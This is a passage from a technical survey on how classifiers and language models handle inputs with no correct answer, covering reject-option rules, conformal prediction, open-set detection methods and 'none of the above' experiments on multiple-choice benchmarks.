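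| Raccoon that resembles a dog | 0.98 | 2 | 0.01 + 0.60 = 0.61 | decline |
| Half-hidden animal in odd light | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.125 + 0.12 = 0.245 | decline |

No threshold on p(x) can accept the clear dog and decline the raccoon, because both have 0.98. Likewise, no threshold on the density ratio can separate the clear dog from the blur, because both have 0.1. The half-hidden animal is somewhat ambiguous and somewhat unfamiliar. Two separate checks would accept it if they used the limits that the rule sets when the other term is zero, which are a p(x) below 0.6 or a ratio above 0.67. The rule declines the picture because it adds the moderate ambiguity and the moderate unfamiliarity together.

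Older rules are special cases. If answering an unfamiliar input carries no penalty (c_out = 0), only the first term remains, which gives Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty, and the rule depends only on the density ratio.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule of the same form that explicitly includes the share of unfamiliar inputs. Its second term is the odds that x is unfamiliar, multiplied by the extra loss from answering such an input instead of declining it. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every refusal has a loss of c, the rule simplifies to answering when q × p > 1 − c, where q is the probability that x is familiar. A single threshold on q × p can therefore serve both reasons for declining, but a threshold on softmax confidence cannot, because softmax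 confidence estimates only p.

The derivation requires only two populations of inputs, those with a right answer on the list and those without, so the second need not be unfamiliar. It could consist of ordinary questions with the right option deleted, and the rule would then address existence uncertainty directly. In practice, developers usually estimate the ratio with detectors of unusual inputs, which again measure novelty rather than whether a right answer exists.

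In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) work through the case where one class is missing from training. Suppose there are three known classes. For one picture, the missing class has a probability of 0.1 and each known class 0.3. For another, the missing class has 0.97 and each known class 0.01. A perfect classifier of the known classes gives each of them one third in both cases, so a confidence threshold must treat the two pictures alike. They add that the optimal rule declines when confidence is *above* a threshold, the opposite of normal practice. This is correct, but the threshold changes with each picture and depends on the probabilities that include the missing class, so the result does not mean that high confidence is a sign of a new class.

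### Conformal prediction and the empty set

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, so it can express ambiguity and lack of fit differently. The developer first chooses an error level ε, here 0.1, and a score for how strange an example would be as a member of a class. The distance from the centre of the class will do. The method then works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled pictures that played no part in training, say 19 for each class, and measure how far each lies from the centre of its own class.
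2. Suppose that the new picture is a dog, and measure its distance from the centre of the dog class.
3. Count how many of the 19 dogs are at least that far away, add 1 for the new picture, and divide by 20. This is the p-value of "dog".
4. Keep "dog" if its p-value is above ε, and repeat the test for the other labels.

If the new picture is a dog from the same source as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 20. The set leaves out the label "dog" only if the picture is one of the two strangest, which has a probability of 10%. The guarantee therefore holds however poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier produces less useful sets.

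| Picture | p-value of dog | p-value of frog | p-value of bird | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | dog |
| Blur that could be a frog or a bird | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | frog, bird |
| Raccoon | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | empty |

For two-class problems, *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection. It also describes two numbers that do not depend on ε. Credibility is the largest p-value, and confidence here means 1 minus the second largest. In the table, the raccoon and the clear dog both have a confidence of 0.95, but their credibilities are 0.10 and 0.60. The blur has a confidence of 0.75 and a credibility of 0.35. Low confidence indicates doubt about which label is right, and low credibility indicates that no label fits well.

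However, the guarantee itself assumes that one of the labels is right. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues count every empty set as an error when they calculate how often a single-label set is wrong:

error rate of single-label sets = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

With ε = 0.1, 4% empty sets and 80% single-label sets, this is 7.5%. Within the theory an empty set is always a mistake, so reading it as "no label fits" goes beyond what the theory proves. The theory does limit false alarms, since at most a share ε of familiar inputs can get an empty set, but it gives no guarantee about how many unfamiliar inputs, such as raccoons, will get one.

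The limit on false alarms is loose when ε is large. At ε = 0.4 the blur would lose both of its labels, although it is still ambiguous between them. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) estimated a separate density for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and treated the empty set as "I don't know". When they aimed for sets that contained the right label half the time, the sets had 2.7 labels on average, yet 25.2% of them were empty. Every photograph had a right label among the 1,000, so all the empty sets were false alarms. Aiming to include the right label more often produces fewer false alarms but larger sets.

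### When the score underneath is a softmax probability

Many conformal methods do not use distances or densities. For example, the standard method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) scores an example as 1 minus the softmax probability of its true class. The prediction set contains every class whose softmax probability reaches a threshold.

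Hechtlinger and colleagues point out that this makes an empty set most likely when all the classes tie, which is exactly when the set should contain all of them. With a threshold of 0.4, a picture with one third for each of dog, frog and bird gets an empty set, while a raccoon, which belongs to none of these classes, gets the single label "dog" if its share for "dog" is 0.98. Both sets are misleading. If the threshold is below one third, no picture can get an empty set, because the highest of three shares is always at least one third. Conformal prediction also can't recover the level of the logits that softmax discards, so two inputs with the same shares always get the same set.

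Density scores avoid this problem, but they help only when cases with no correct label look unusual for every class. The list of cities without Canberra doesn't look unusual in this way, so they don't help there.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, drop the assumption that the known labels are complete. They show that if a method considers only labels it has already seen, its coverage (how often its prediction set contains the true label) can't exceed the probability that the next label is one of these. In their example, the next label after 100 examples has a 50% chance of being new, so a method with a 90% coverage target reaches at most 50%.

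Their solution is to add a "joker" to the set whenever a statistical test can't rule out a new label. The joker stands for any label not seen before. The test is related to the Good–Turing estimate, which estimates the probability that the next label is new as the share of observations whose label has appeared exactly once. If 30 of 100 photographs show people who appear in no other photograph, the estimated probability that the next photograph shows someone new is 30%. A set such as {frog, joker} can express both kinds of uncertainty, and the method guarantees that the set contains the true label, or the joker in its place, at the chosen rate.

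This guarantee covers existence uncertainty, but it requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New labels therefore have to keep appearing as they did while the developer collected the data. This is plausible for a camera that photographs visitors from a steady population, but the assumption fails if someone starts deleting correct options after calibration.

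### What the rules need to know

The rule with two scores needs the density of unfamiliar inputs, which familiar data alone cannot supply. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no algorithm trained only on familiar examples is guaranteed to get close to the optimal rule for every possible distribution of unfamiliar inputs, however many examples it has. For instance, after training on pictures of dogs, frogs and birds, the unfamiliar inputs could be raccoons or cartoon frogs. The optimal rule differs between these two cases, and the training data give no reason to prefer either.

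The result allows for every possible distribution, so success may still be possible under extra assumptions. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves several impossibility theorems but also finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify assumptions that help. One is that a gap wider than a known distance τ separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A system can then accept only those inputs that lie within τ of a training example. No unfamiliar input is that close, and with enough examples the system will accept nearly all familiar ones. Assuming only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide is not enough, because they may still lie arbitrarily close together.

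Pictures of new animals may satisfy this assumption, but questions without answers often won't, at least in their wording, since deleting Canberra changes only one word. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a gap may still exist in the internal representations of a suitably trained network, so whether the assumption holds there depends largely on what the network has learned to separate.

The alternative, which both *SCOD* and Narasimhan and colleagues propose, is to record the inputs that a deployed system receives, without labelling them. A second classifier learns to tell these recordings from familiar examples, and so estimates how much more common an input is among the recordings. Suppose 90% of the recorded inputs are familiar, and an input is 3 times as common among the recordings as among familiar inputs. The ratio that the rule needs is then (3 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 21. Narasimhan and colleagues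 estimate the 90% from a few inputs that are certain to be familiar.

Their experiments show how much the sample matters. They measured the combined penalty for errors on familiar images and answers to unfamiliar ones, averaged over different rates of declining, so lower figures are better. For a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested with unfamiliar photographs of places, plain softmax confidence scored 0.338. The rule with two scores reached 0.305 when its unfamiliar sample came from a collection of random images, and 0.182 when it came from OpenImages. When the unfamiliar test images were house numbers, the OpenImages version scored 0.315, slightly worse than plain confidence at 0.307.

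Doing without a sample is also risky, because the optimal rule depends on the quality of the estimates that go into it. On ImageNet, a version that replaced the density ratio with an existing detector of unusual images lowered the loss from 0.241 to 0.145 when the unfamiliar images were celebrity faces, but raised it from 0.325 to 0.378 on ImageNet-O, another set of images outside the known classes.

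Recorded inputs cover only the kinds of missing answer that users have already encountered. For multiple-choice questions, a developer can also create examples by deleting the correct option. But a ratio estimated from those examples may not apply to questions with false premises.

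## Experiments with image classifiers shown classes they never learned

Researchers can test a classifier on pictures for which it has no right answer by leaving some classes out of its training. For example, they train it on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and test it on pictures from all ten. None of its six labels fits the pictures from the other four classes. Each test picture gets a score, such as its highest softmax probability, and the AUROC measures how well the score ranks pictures from learned classes above those from held-out ones.

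*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses this design and adds a larger version. In the larger version, large classifiers learn the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the held-out pictures come from two sets of 1,000 other categories. The "hard" set resembles the learned classes more closely than the "easy" set does.

Related experiments take the unfamiliar pictures from a different collection, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles, but these pictures may differ in more than their content. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) point out that many tests used scene photographs in which faulty resizing had left artificial noise. One detector had a published AUROC of 0.982 on these photographs, but only 0.518, close to guessing, when Kim and colleagues repaired the resizing. They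 also trained on fewer classes, so the noise may not explain the whole drop.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax with an extra output for "unknown". This output is a null option whose logit depends on how far a picture lies from the training examples of its likeliest classes. The method works as follows:

1. For each class, take the training pictures that the network classifies correctly and average their lists of logits. The average for "hammerhead shark" also has fairly high values for other sharks and low ones for baseballs.
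2. Measure how far each of these pictures lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances (the experiments used 20). The curve turns any distance into a probability that a picture is an outlier for that class.
3. For a new picture, find the outlier probability for each of the top classes, for example the top ten, and cut the class's logit accordingly. For a given outlier probability, the top class loses the largest share.
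4. Add up the amounts removed and use the total as the logit of "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the reduced logits and "unknown" together. Decline if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The procedure above follows the paper's text rather than its printed formula, which would cut logits most for the most typical pictures. The table applies the procedure to an invented raccoon picture. For simplicity, it reduces only the "dog" logit, by 70%.

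| Output | Logit | Softmax | Logit after the cut | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 0.976 | 1.8 | 0.073 |
| Frog | 2 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.089 |
| Bird | 1 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.033 |
| Unknown | – | – | 4.2 | 0.805 |

The method works only if the leading logits are positive, because cutting 70% from a logit of −8 would raise it to −2.4. Bendale and Boult also suggest choosing the settings with a sample that includes unknown pictures, so OpenMax still partly depends on such examples.

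Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with 50,000 pictures from its 1,000 classes and 30,000 that belonged to none of them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more pictures correctly than the best softmax threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. But half of the 30,000 were "fooling" images, artificial patterns that an algorithm generates to make a network nearly certain of some class. OpenMax was especially good at rejecting these, so the overall gain is weaker evidence that it helps with ordinary pictures of new things. Bendale and Boult keep the probability threshold in the last step because an unknown kind of shark, for example, can lie close to the average of a known one.

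Kim and colleagues later tested OpenMax without fooling images, on a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. OpenMax did better than softmax confidence on unrelated objects (AUROC of 0.880 against 0.831) and on places (0.860 against 0.833). It did slightly worse on new classes related to the learned ones (0.756 against 0.775) and much worse on dishes of food (0.675 against 0.807). Distance from the class averages is therefore not a reliable sign that every class is wrong.

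### Softmax probability, highest logit and energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Two simpler scores keep it: the highest logit, and the energy score, which uses the log-sum-exp of the logits. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compares both with the highest softmax probability. The table gives average AUROCs for ordinarily trained networks.

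| Pictures to detect | Highest softmax probability | Highest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out classes, small tests | 0.889 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| Other collections, small tests | 0.934 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Held-out classes, large tests | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Known classes with a changed appearance, large tests | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.780 |

In the small tests, keeping the level added about one percentage point. In the large tests it added nothing for held-out classes, although softmax confidence left much room for improvement. It did help with the pictures in the last row, which show known classes in blurred or noisy photographs, in artworks, or against unusual backgrounds. For artworks alone, energy raised the AUROC from 0.805 to 0.870.

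Wang and colleagues recommend the two logit-based scores for both kinds of test. But an artwork of a known animal still has a right label on the list. So in the large tests, the extra information in the logits helped detect novelty, meaning an unusual appearance, but barely helped detect that the right class was missing.

Wang and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its softmax probability evenly over the classes for pictures from an extra collection. In the small tests, with the highest logit as the score, this raised the average AUROC for detecting pictures from other collections from 0.944 to 0.986. In the large tests it often made detection worse. For the easier set of held-out bird species, the AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.792 with one extra collection and to 0.752 with another. They attribute the difference to the extra pictures, which closely resembled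 the unfamiliar test pictures in the small tests but not in the large ones.

### Whether more accurate classifiers are better at detecting new classes

A classifier that is better at telling dogs from wolves might also be better at noticing that a raccoon is neither. In the small tests, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on learned classes and AUROC for held-out classes. Across different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy set. Among ResNets, a widely used family of image networks, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

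They used this link to improve the simplest method. With longer training, more varied versions of the training pictures and other standard ways of raising accuracy, the highest logit gave the best published results on four of six small benchmarks. When they applied the same improvements to a leading specialized method, its advantage almost disappeared. So some of the progress that earlier papers credited to special detection methods may have come from comparing them with poorly trained baselines.

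Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A more accurate network is probably better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a better warning. But good calibration on pictures with a right label does not guarantee low confidence on pictures without one.

Later results at large scale weaken the link between a classifier's accuracy and its ability to detect unfamiliar pictures. Wang and colleagues found that the link became negative, although they compared only four training methods, two of which used extra outlier pictures. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports a more controlled test, which applied 21 detection methods to 56 ImageNet networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and differed only in their training. The test used eight collections of unfamiliar pictures. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of the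 standard ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, it declined very slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08).

The two findings are compatible if detection improves when accuracy comes from a larger or better architecture, but not when it comes from some training techniques. Krumpl and colleagues found that techniques such as blending pairs of training pictures narrow the range of the highest logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. This most hurts methods that rely on logits or particular activation patterns.

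Label smoothing, one of the techniques that Vaze and colleagues used, replaces a training label of 100% "dog" with, for example, 90% "dog" and 10% spread evenly over all the classes. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that on familiar pictures this can raise accuracy but makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On ImageNet, networks trained this way had to leave almost every picture unclassified to keep their error rate to 1%. The researchers argue that the altered labels push the highest logit down more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. Rescaling the logits after training largely fixed the problem.

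### Why detecting new classes conflicts with catching errors

A deployed classifier should decline to classify a picture if its answer would be wrong, whether the picture shows a new class or a known class that it confuses with another. Most tests of novelty detection instead count every picture from a known class as familiar and reward a high score for it, even if the classifier gets it wrong.

Suppose a correctly classified dog scores 0.9, a misclassified frog 0.5 and a raccoon 0.6. The AUROC for separating the two familiar pictures from the raccoon is 0.5, because the frog scores lower than the raccoon. If a new method changes only the frog's score, raising it to 0.95, the AUROC becomes 1. But any threshold that accepts the dog now also accepts the misclassified frog, whereas a threshold of 0.7 on the old scores accepted only the dog.

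In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) found that much of the progress in novelty detection came from such changes. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and set the threshold for each score to accept 95% of the correct answers. At those thresholds, softmax confidence also accepted 52% of the errors on known classes, and energy accepted 70%.

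The energy formula may explain this. A clear image of a dog, with logits of 10 for "dog" and 0 for both "frog" and "bird", has a log-sum-exp of 10.00. A blurry image that could be a frog or a bird, with logits of 0 for "dog" and 10 for each of the others, has a log-sum-exp of 10.69. The blurry image therefore counts as more acceptable under the energy score, even though answering "frog" or "bird" would be wrong about half the time. Softmax confidence is 0.9999 for the clear image and 0.5 for the blurry one.

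Kim and colleagues reported the same conflict a year earlier. The error rate on known classes, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 4.2% with softmax confidence, 5.9% with OpenMax, and 7.4% with a version of energy that they had fine-tuned on outlier pictures. Without the threshold, all three networks were correct about 81% of the time, so the difference comes almost entirely from the scores. Averaging the predictions of five networks gave the lowest error rate, 3.0%, partly because the averaged predictions were more accurate. It also raised the AUROC for related new classes from 0.775 to 0.791.

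A later study of label smoothing by Xia and colleagues also found that scores for detecting unfamiliar pictures did poorly at catching errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies with the same result. A developer who replaces softmax confidence with a novelty score may therefore reject more raccoons but accept more misclassified frogs.

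### A score that combines both

Xia and Bouganis proposed a way to add information about novelty without losing much of what softmax confidence reveals about errors. Their method, SIRC, starts with a softmax score s, such as the highest probability, and adds a second score that measures how typical the network's internal activations are. One choice for the second score is the residual, the part of a picture's activations that lies outside the main directions in which familiar pictures vary. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the second score lies above its average for familiar pictures, their default settings give

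combined score = −(1 − s) × (1 + e^(−(z + 3)))

A higher score makes the system more likely to answer. For a typical picture z is 0, so the last factor is 1.05 and the ranking depends almost entirely on s. The factor grows quickly only when z is far below zero. A clear picture of a dog with s = 0.98 and z = 0 scores −0.021, while a picture of a raccoon with the same s but z = −5 scores −0.168, the same as a typical picture with s = 0.84. If the softmax confidence s is exactly 1, the second score has no effect because the first factor is 0.

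The AUROCs below measure separation between correctly classified pictures and each kind of picture the system should decline. SIRC here combines softmax entropy with the residual.

| Score | Errors on known classes | Unfamiliar pictures, average | Related new classes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.856 | 0.893 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.859 | 0.905 |
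| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 0.820 | 0.949 |
| SIRC | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.859 | 0.990 |

SIRC matched entropy at catching errors and was better on average at detecting unfamiliar images. However, it gained nothing on new classes related to the known ones. Its largest gain was on random noise, which any check for unusual images should catch. The table supports adding SIRC to softmax confidence, since it takes little extra computation, but not relying on it to detect ordinary-looking images that belong to none of the known classes.

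*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) objects that Xia and Bouganis evaluated familiar and unfamiliar pictures separately, although a deployed system receives both. The criticism applies to these AUROCs, but Xia and Bouganis also mixed the two kinds of picture in varying proportions and measured the average loss on accepted answers. SIRC improved on softmax confidence most consistently, but softmax confidence was best when errors on known classes dominated the loss. The optimal rule in the previous section likewise depends on the loss assigned to each outcome and on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so no fixed score can be best in every deployment.

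### The case for softmax confidence

In these comparisons, softmax confidence does better than theory alone would suggest. Pearce and colleagues note that methods designed to capture this kind of uncertainty typically improve AUROC by only 1 to 5 percentage points over softmax confidence. They set out to explain why softmax confidence does so well when it has no obvious way to detect unfamiliar pictures.

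Part of their answer is that the last layer's weight vectors are evenly spread. To test this, they trained small networks on three kinds of handwritten digit, with these vectors either fixed in various arrangements or trained freely. All the networks were about 99.5% accurate on the digits, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained vectors were good at detecting that pictures of clothing belonged to none of the three classes.

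Pearce and colleagues illustrated the other part, that deep networks respond mainly to the features that distinguish their classes, by giving a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence contained shapes that resembled digits, so confidence followed the features of the classes even among random inputs.

They also object to a common illustration of softmax's weakness, a plot with two input features in which confidence keeps rising far from the data. Many of the distant points are scaled-up copies of training points, but images can't be scaled up as far because their brightness has a limited range. A network with only two inputs also has few features to extract.

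This defence applies to pictures from unrelated collections, and Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may be less effective on other kinds of unfamiliar input. New classes related to the learned ones are one such kind, because the two share features. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the network's confidence was slightly higher for related new classes than for pictures of known classes that it misclassified.

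Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the approach more broadly. They argue that uncertainty scores fail to separate ambiguous pictures from unfamiliar ones, and that distance scores fail to separate atypical pictures from unfamiliar ones. In their view, combined scores, larger models and training on outliers do not remove these errors. Xia and Bouganis had already argued that confusing ambiguous and unfamiliar pictures does no harm if the system should decline to answer in both cases.

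Both positions can be right because they concern different uses. A system that only has to avoid wrong answers can treat a blurred frog and a raccoon alike. But a system that sends the blurred frog to a person with the question "Is this a frog or a bird?" should not send the raccoon with the same question. It has to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, and low softmax confidence does not show which kind is present.

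### What fixed classes cannot show about language models

An image classifier chooses among the same classes for every picture, and it may have hundreds of training examples of each. OpenMax relies on this when it calculates an average for each class. Multiple-choice options, however, change from question to question. Option B may be Sydney in one question and a chemical element in the next, so there is no typical "B" to measure distance from. Even an answer with a fixed meaning, such as "Canberra", is right for some questions and wrong for others.

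The design also requires that the classifier never learned the held-out classes, which is already hard to guarantee for large image models. In the experiments by Vaze and colleagues, one network did not follow the link between accuracy and detection, and they note that its earlier training had included categories from the supposedly unseen sets. A language model has often learned the answer that is removed from its options, so it has a different task, which is to detect that a learned answer is missing.

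Whether a right answer exists depends on the list of labels as well as the input. Kim and colleagues give the example of a new breed of dog. It is an unknown class for a classifier of dog breeds, but a classifier that only separates dogs from cats should answer "dog". A measure of how unusual the picture looks therefore cannot determine whether a right answer exists without the list of labels. An image classifier can learn one list during training, whereas a language model receives a new list with each question and has to check the candidate answers against it. Testing this ability requires keeping the question the same and changing only the options.

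## Experiments that remove the right answer from a language model's options

Researchers can delete the right option and keep the question and the wrong options the same, as in the earlier example of Australia's capital without Canberra. A model that picks Canberra from the full list and Sydney from the shortened one has failed at the only new part of the task, which is to report that no option is right. The same design works for lists of software tools, which the next section covers.

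Studies differ in how the model can respond. Some offer only the remaining options. Others also tell the model it can reply "none", or replace the deleted answer with a null option such as "none of the above", which keeps the list the same length.

The design assumes that all the remaining options are wrong, which isn't always true. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate whose basic structure has developed. The right answer is "a fetus", but once that option is removed, "an embryo" is a defensible choice. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer to 100 medical examination questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked all 100 questions, and only 68 stayed in the test. Without this check,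 a study will count some reasonable answers as failures.

### An early test with lists of ten replies

In *None of the Above*, Feng, Mehri and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of experiment on a small neural network that picked replies in technical-support chats. For each conversation, the network gave a logit to every reply in a list of ten, which contained the real reply and nine random ones from other conversations. In half of the test lists, the researchers replaced the real reply with a null token. In the other half, they replaced the first wrong reply instead, so every list contained a null token but only half contained the real reply.

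They tried several ways to detect the lists without a real reply, including a threshold on the highest score and a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results. The table gives the average F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Guessing scores about 50, and perfect detection scores 100.

| Method | Using logits | Using softmax values |
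|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest score | 64.2 | 60.1 |
| Classifier that reads all scores, null token included | 87.8 | 74.3 |
| Classifier that reads all scores, null token removed | 80.5 | 78.3 |

Most of the gap in the second row disappears in the third, so the second row is weaker evidence than it seems that logits contain information that softmax discards. The network had never seen the null token in training and processed it as an unknown word, so much of the apparent advantage came from that token's score.

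The order of the candidates may be a bigger problem. The classifier has a separate weight for each place in the list, and Feng and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled the candidates. If the real reply always came first, the classifier could just check whether the first score was high. This would not work in a deployed system, where the right reply, if there is one, could be anywhere in the list.

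Their results for longer lists suggest that this happened. When the network had to pick the null token, its F1 fell from 77.7 with 2 candidates to 37.4 with 100, while the classifier's F1 stayed at about 88. With shuffled lists, the classifier would have gained nothing by weighting one position more than another, so it would in effect have added up all the logits. One high logit stands out less in a sum of 100 logits than in a sum of 2, so detection should have become harder as the lists grew. Removing the null token doesn't rule out the problem, because accuracy still didn't fall between the shortest lists (80.0%) and lists of ten (80.5%).

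The threshold uses the highest score wherever it appears, so the order cannot affect it. Logits also beat softmax values with the threshold, by 4 points, and by 6 points in a second network that learned from separate yes/no predictions (61.2 against 54.8). The reliable findings are therefore that logits have a small advantage and that neither kind of score detected missing replies well on its own.

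### When "none of the above" is right

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to large language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". This new option was therefore right whenever the one it replaced had been right.

Accuracy fell sharply. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the null option too rarely, and 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help. The same model was well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues point out that an ordinary question only requires a model to compare the options, but a null option requires it to judge whether each one is right. They then showed the model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true. Its probabilities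 were again well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, where they were overconfident. This format resembles the separate sigmoids described earlier.

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions that they had filtered for suitability. In one version of the questions, the null option replaced the right answer, and in the other it replaced a wrong one. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model | Original question | Null option replaces the right answer | Null option replaces a wrong answer |
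|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9% | 60.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

The paper summarizes the drop as 30–50%, although individual models vary more than that. Claude 3 Haiku did worse than guessing (25%), so it must have avoided the null option. But most models did not ignore that option completely. If they had, replacing a wrong answer with it would have raised their accuracy by leaving only three real options. Instead, their accuracy fell by 6 points on average.

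Models that write out their reasoning before answering lose less accuracy. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same replacement throughout MMLU. Accuracy fell from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, and from 66% to 9% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the medical test by Bedi and colleagues, accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model. The medical test had only 68 questions, so its figures are imprecise, but the difference between the two models is large.

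### Why mathematics is different

The size of the drop also depends on the subject. Tam and colleagues report an average drop of 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics (their abstract gives 14.6% and 48.1%). They suggest that a model solves a mathematics problem first and then compares its result with the options. If the question is "What is 17 × 24?", a model that has calculated 408 can reject the options 398, 418 and 428. But to choose the best definition of a stakeholder, the model has to compare the options with one another, and one of them will always look best.

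If this explanation is correct, the advantage should extend to any question that a model can answer without the options. The drop on "global facts", another MMLU subject, was only 28%, which fits this prediction.

Kim and Jung found a similar difference when they deleted the right option and told models to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5-mini abstained on 85.6% of mathematics questions but only 53.5% of questions from mixed subjects. Its accuracy on the original questions was similar for both sets, at 97.5% and 94.0%. However, the mathematics questions had nine options left and the others only three, so the subject may not account for the whole difference.

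The advantage also seems to depend on whether the model can work through the problem before answering. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple additions with two options and told them to reply only with "A" or "B". GPT-4o was right every time when one option was correct. When both were wrong, it never objected or gave the correct sum, and it did so only 0.9% of the time when warned that the answer might be missing. Models that were allowed to reason step by step became much better at detecting that both options were wrong.

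Even then, detection is far from complete. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on questions with a null option, which was right in one of every four questions, or one of every ten when there were ten options. When the null option was right, the model chose it 58% of the time and a wrong option the other 42%. Of all its null choices, 85% were correct. They conclude that the model mostly picks the null option when its reasoning leads to an answer that is not on the list.

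### Choosing the least incorrect option

When asked for the capital of Australia, a model could rank Canberra above Sydney every time and still treat Sydney as an acceptable answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that language models often work like this. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in every possible order of the options.

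The next experiment turned each option into a separate yes/no question. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the right answers from MMLU but rejected only 41.7% of the wrong ones, even though it had consistently passed over those wrong answers before. GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the right answers and rejected 73.0% of the wrong ones. When "none of the above" replaced the right option, GPT-4o chose it 60.3% of the time and LLaMA 3 70B 22.6%.

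Wang and colleagues also compared the probability of "yes" that the models gave for right and wrong answers. For the four open models, the average for the most convincing wrong option was between 84% and 99% of the average for the right one. But they calculated the average for wrong options only from cases where the model had mistakenly accepted them, which raises it. The comparison therefore shows that the models were confident when they made these mistakes, but not that they generally give right and wrong options similar probabilities of "yes".

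Another possible explanation is that the models tend to say "yes" to any statement, regardless of how they choose from a list. This would also lead them to accept both right and wrong answers at high rates, so the yes/no results alone can't distinguish it from the "least incorrect" account. The null-option results support that account more directly because they involve no yes/no question, but an aversion to null options could also explain them.

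If the hypothesis is correct, accuracy on ordinary questions measures only how well a model handles selection uncertainty. The model needs to rank the right answer first, and how wrong it considers the second option doesn't affect its score. Once the right answer is deleted, the result depends on whether the model considers that second option nearly right or obviously wrong.

### Confidence after the deletion

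A fall in confidence could still warn users when a model picks a wrong option. Tam and colleagues measured GPT-4o mini's confidence as the probability of the option it picked. Replacing the right answer with a null option lowered confidence by only 0.03 on average. The largest fall in any subject was 0.06, in international law, and confidence rose by 0.01 in college mathematics. These averages include questions where the model correctly chose the null option, so they do not show exactly how confident it was in its errors.

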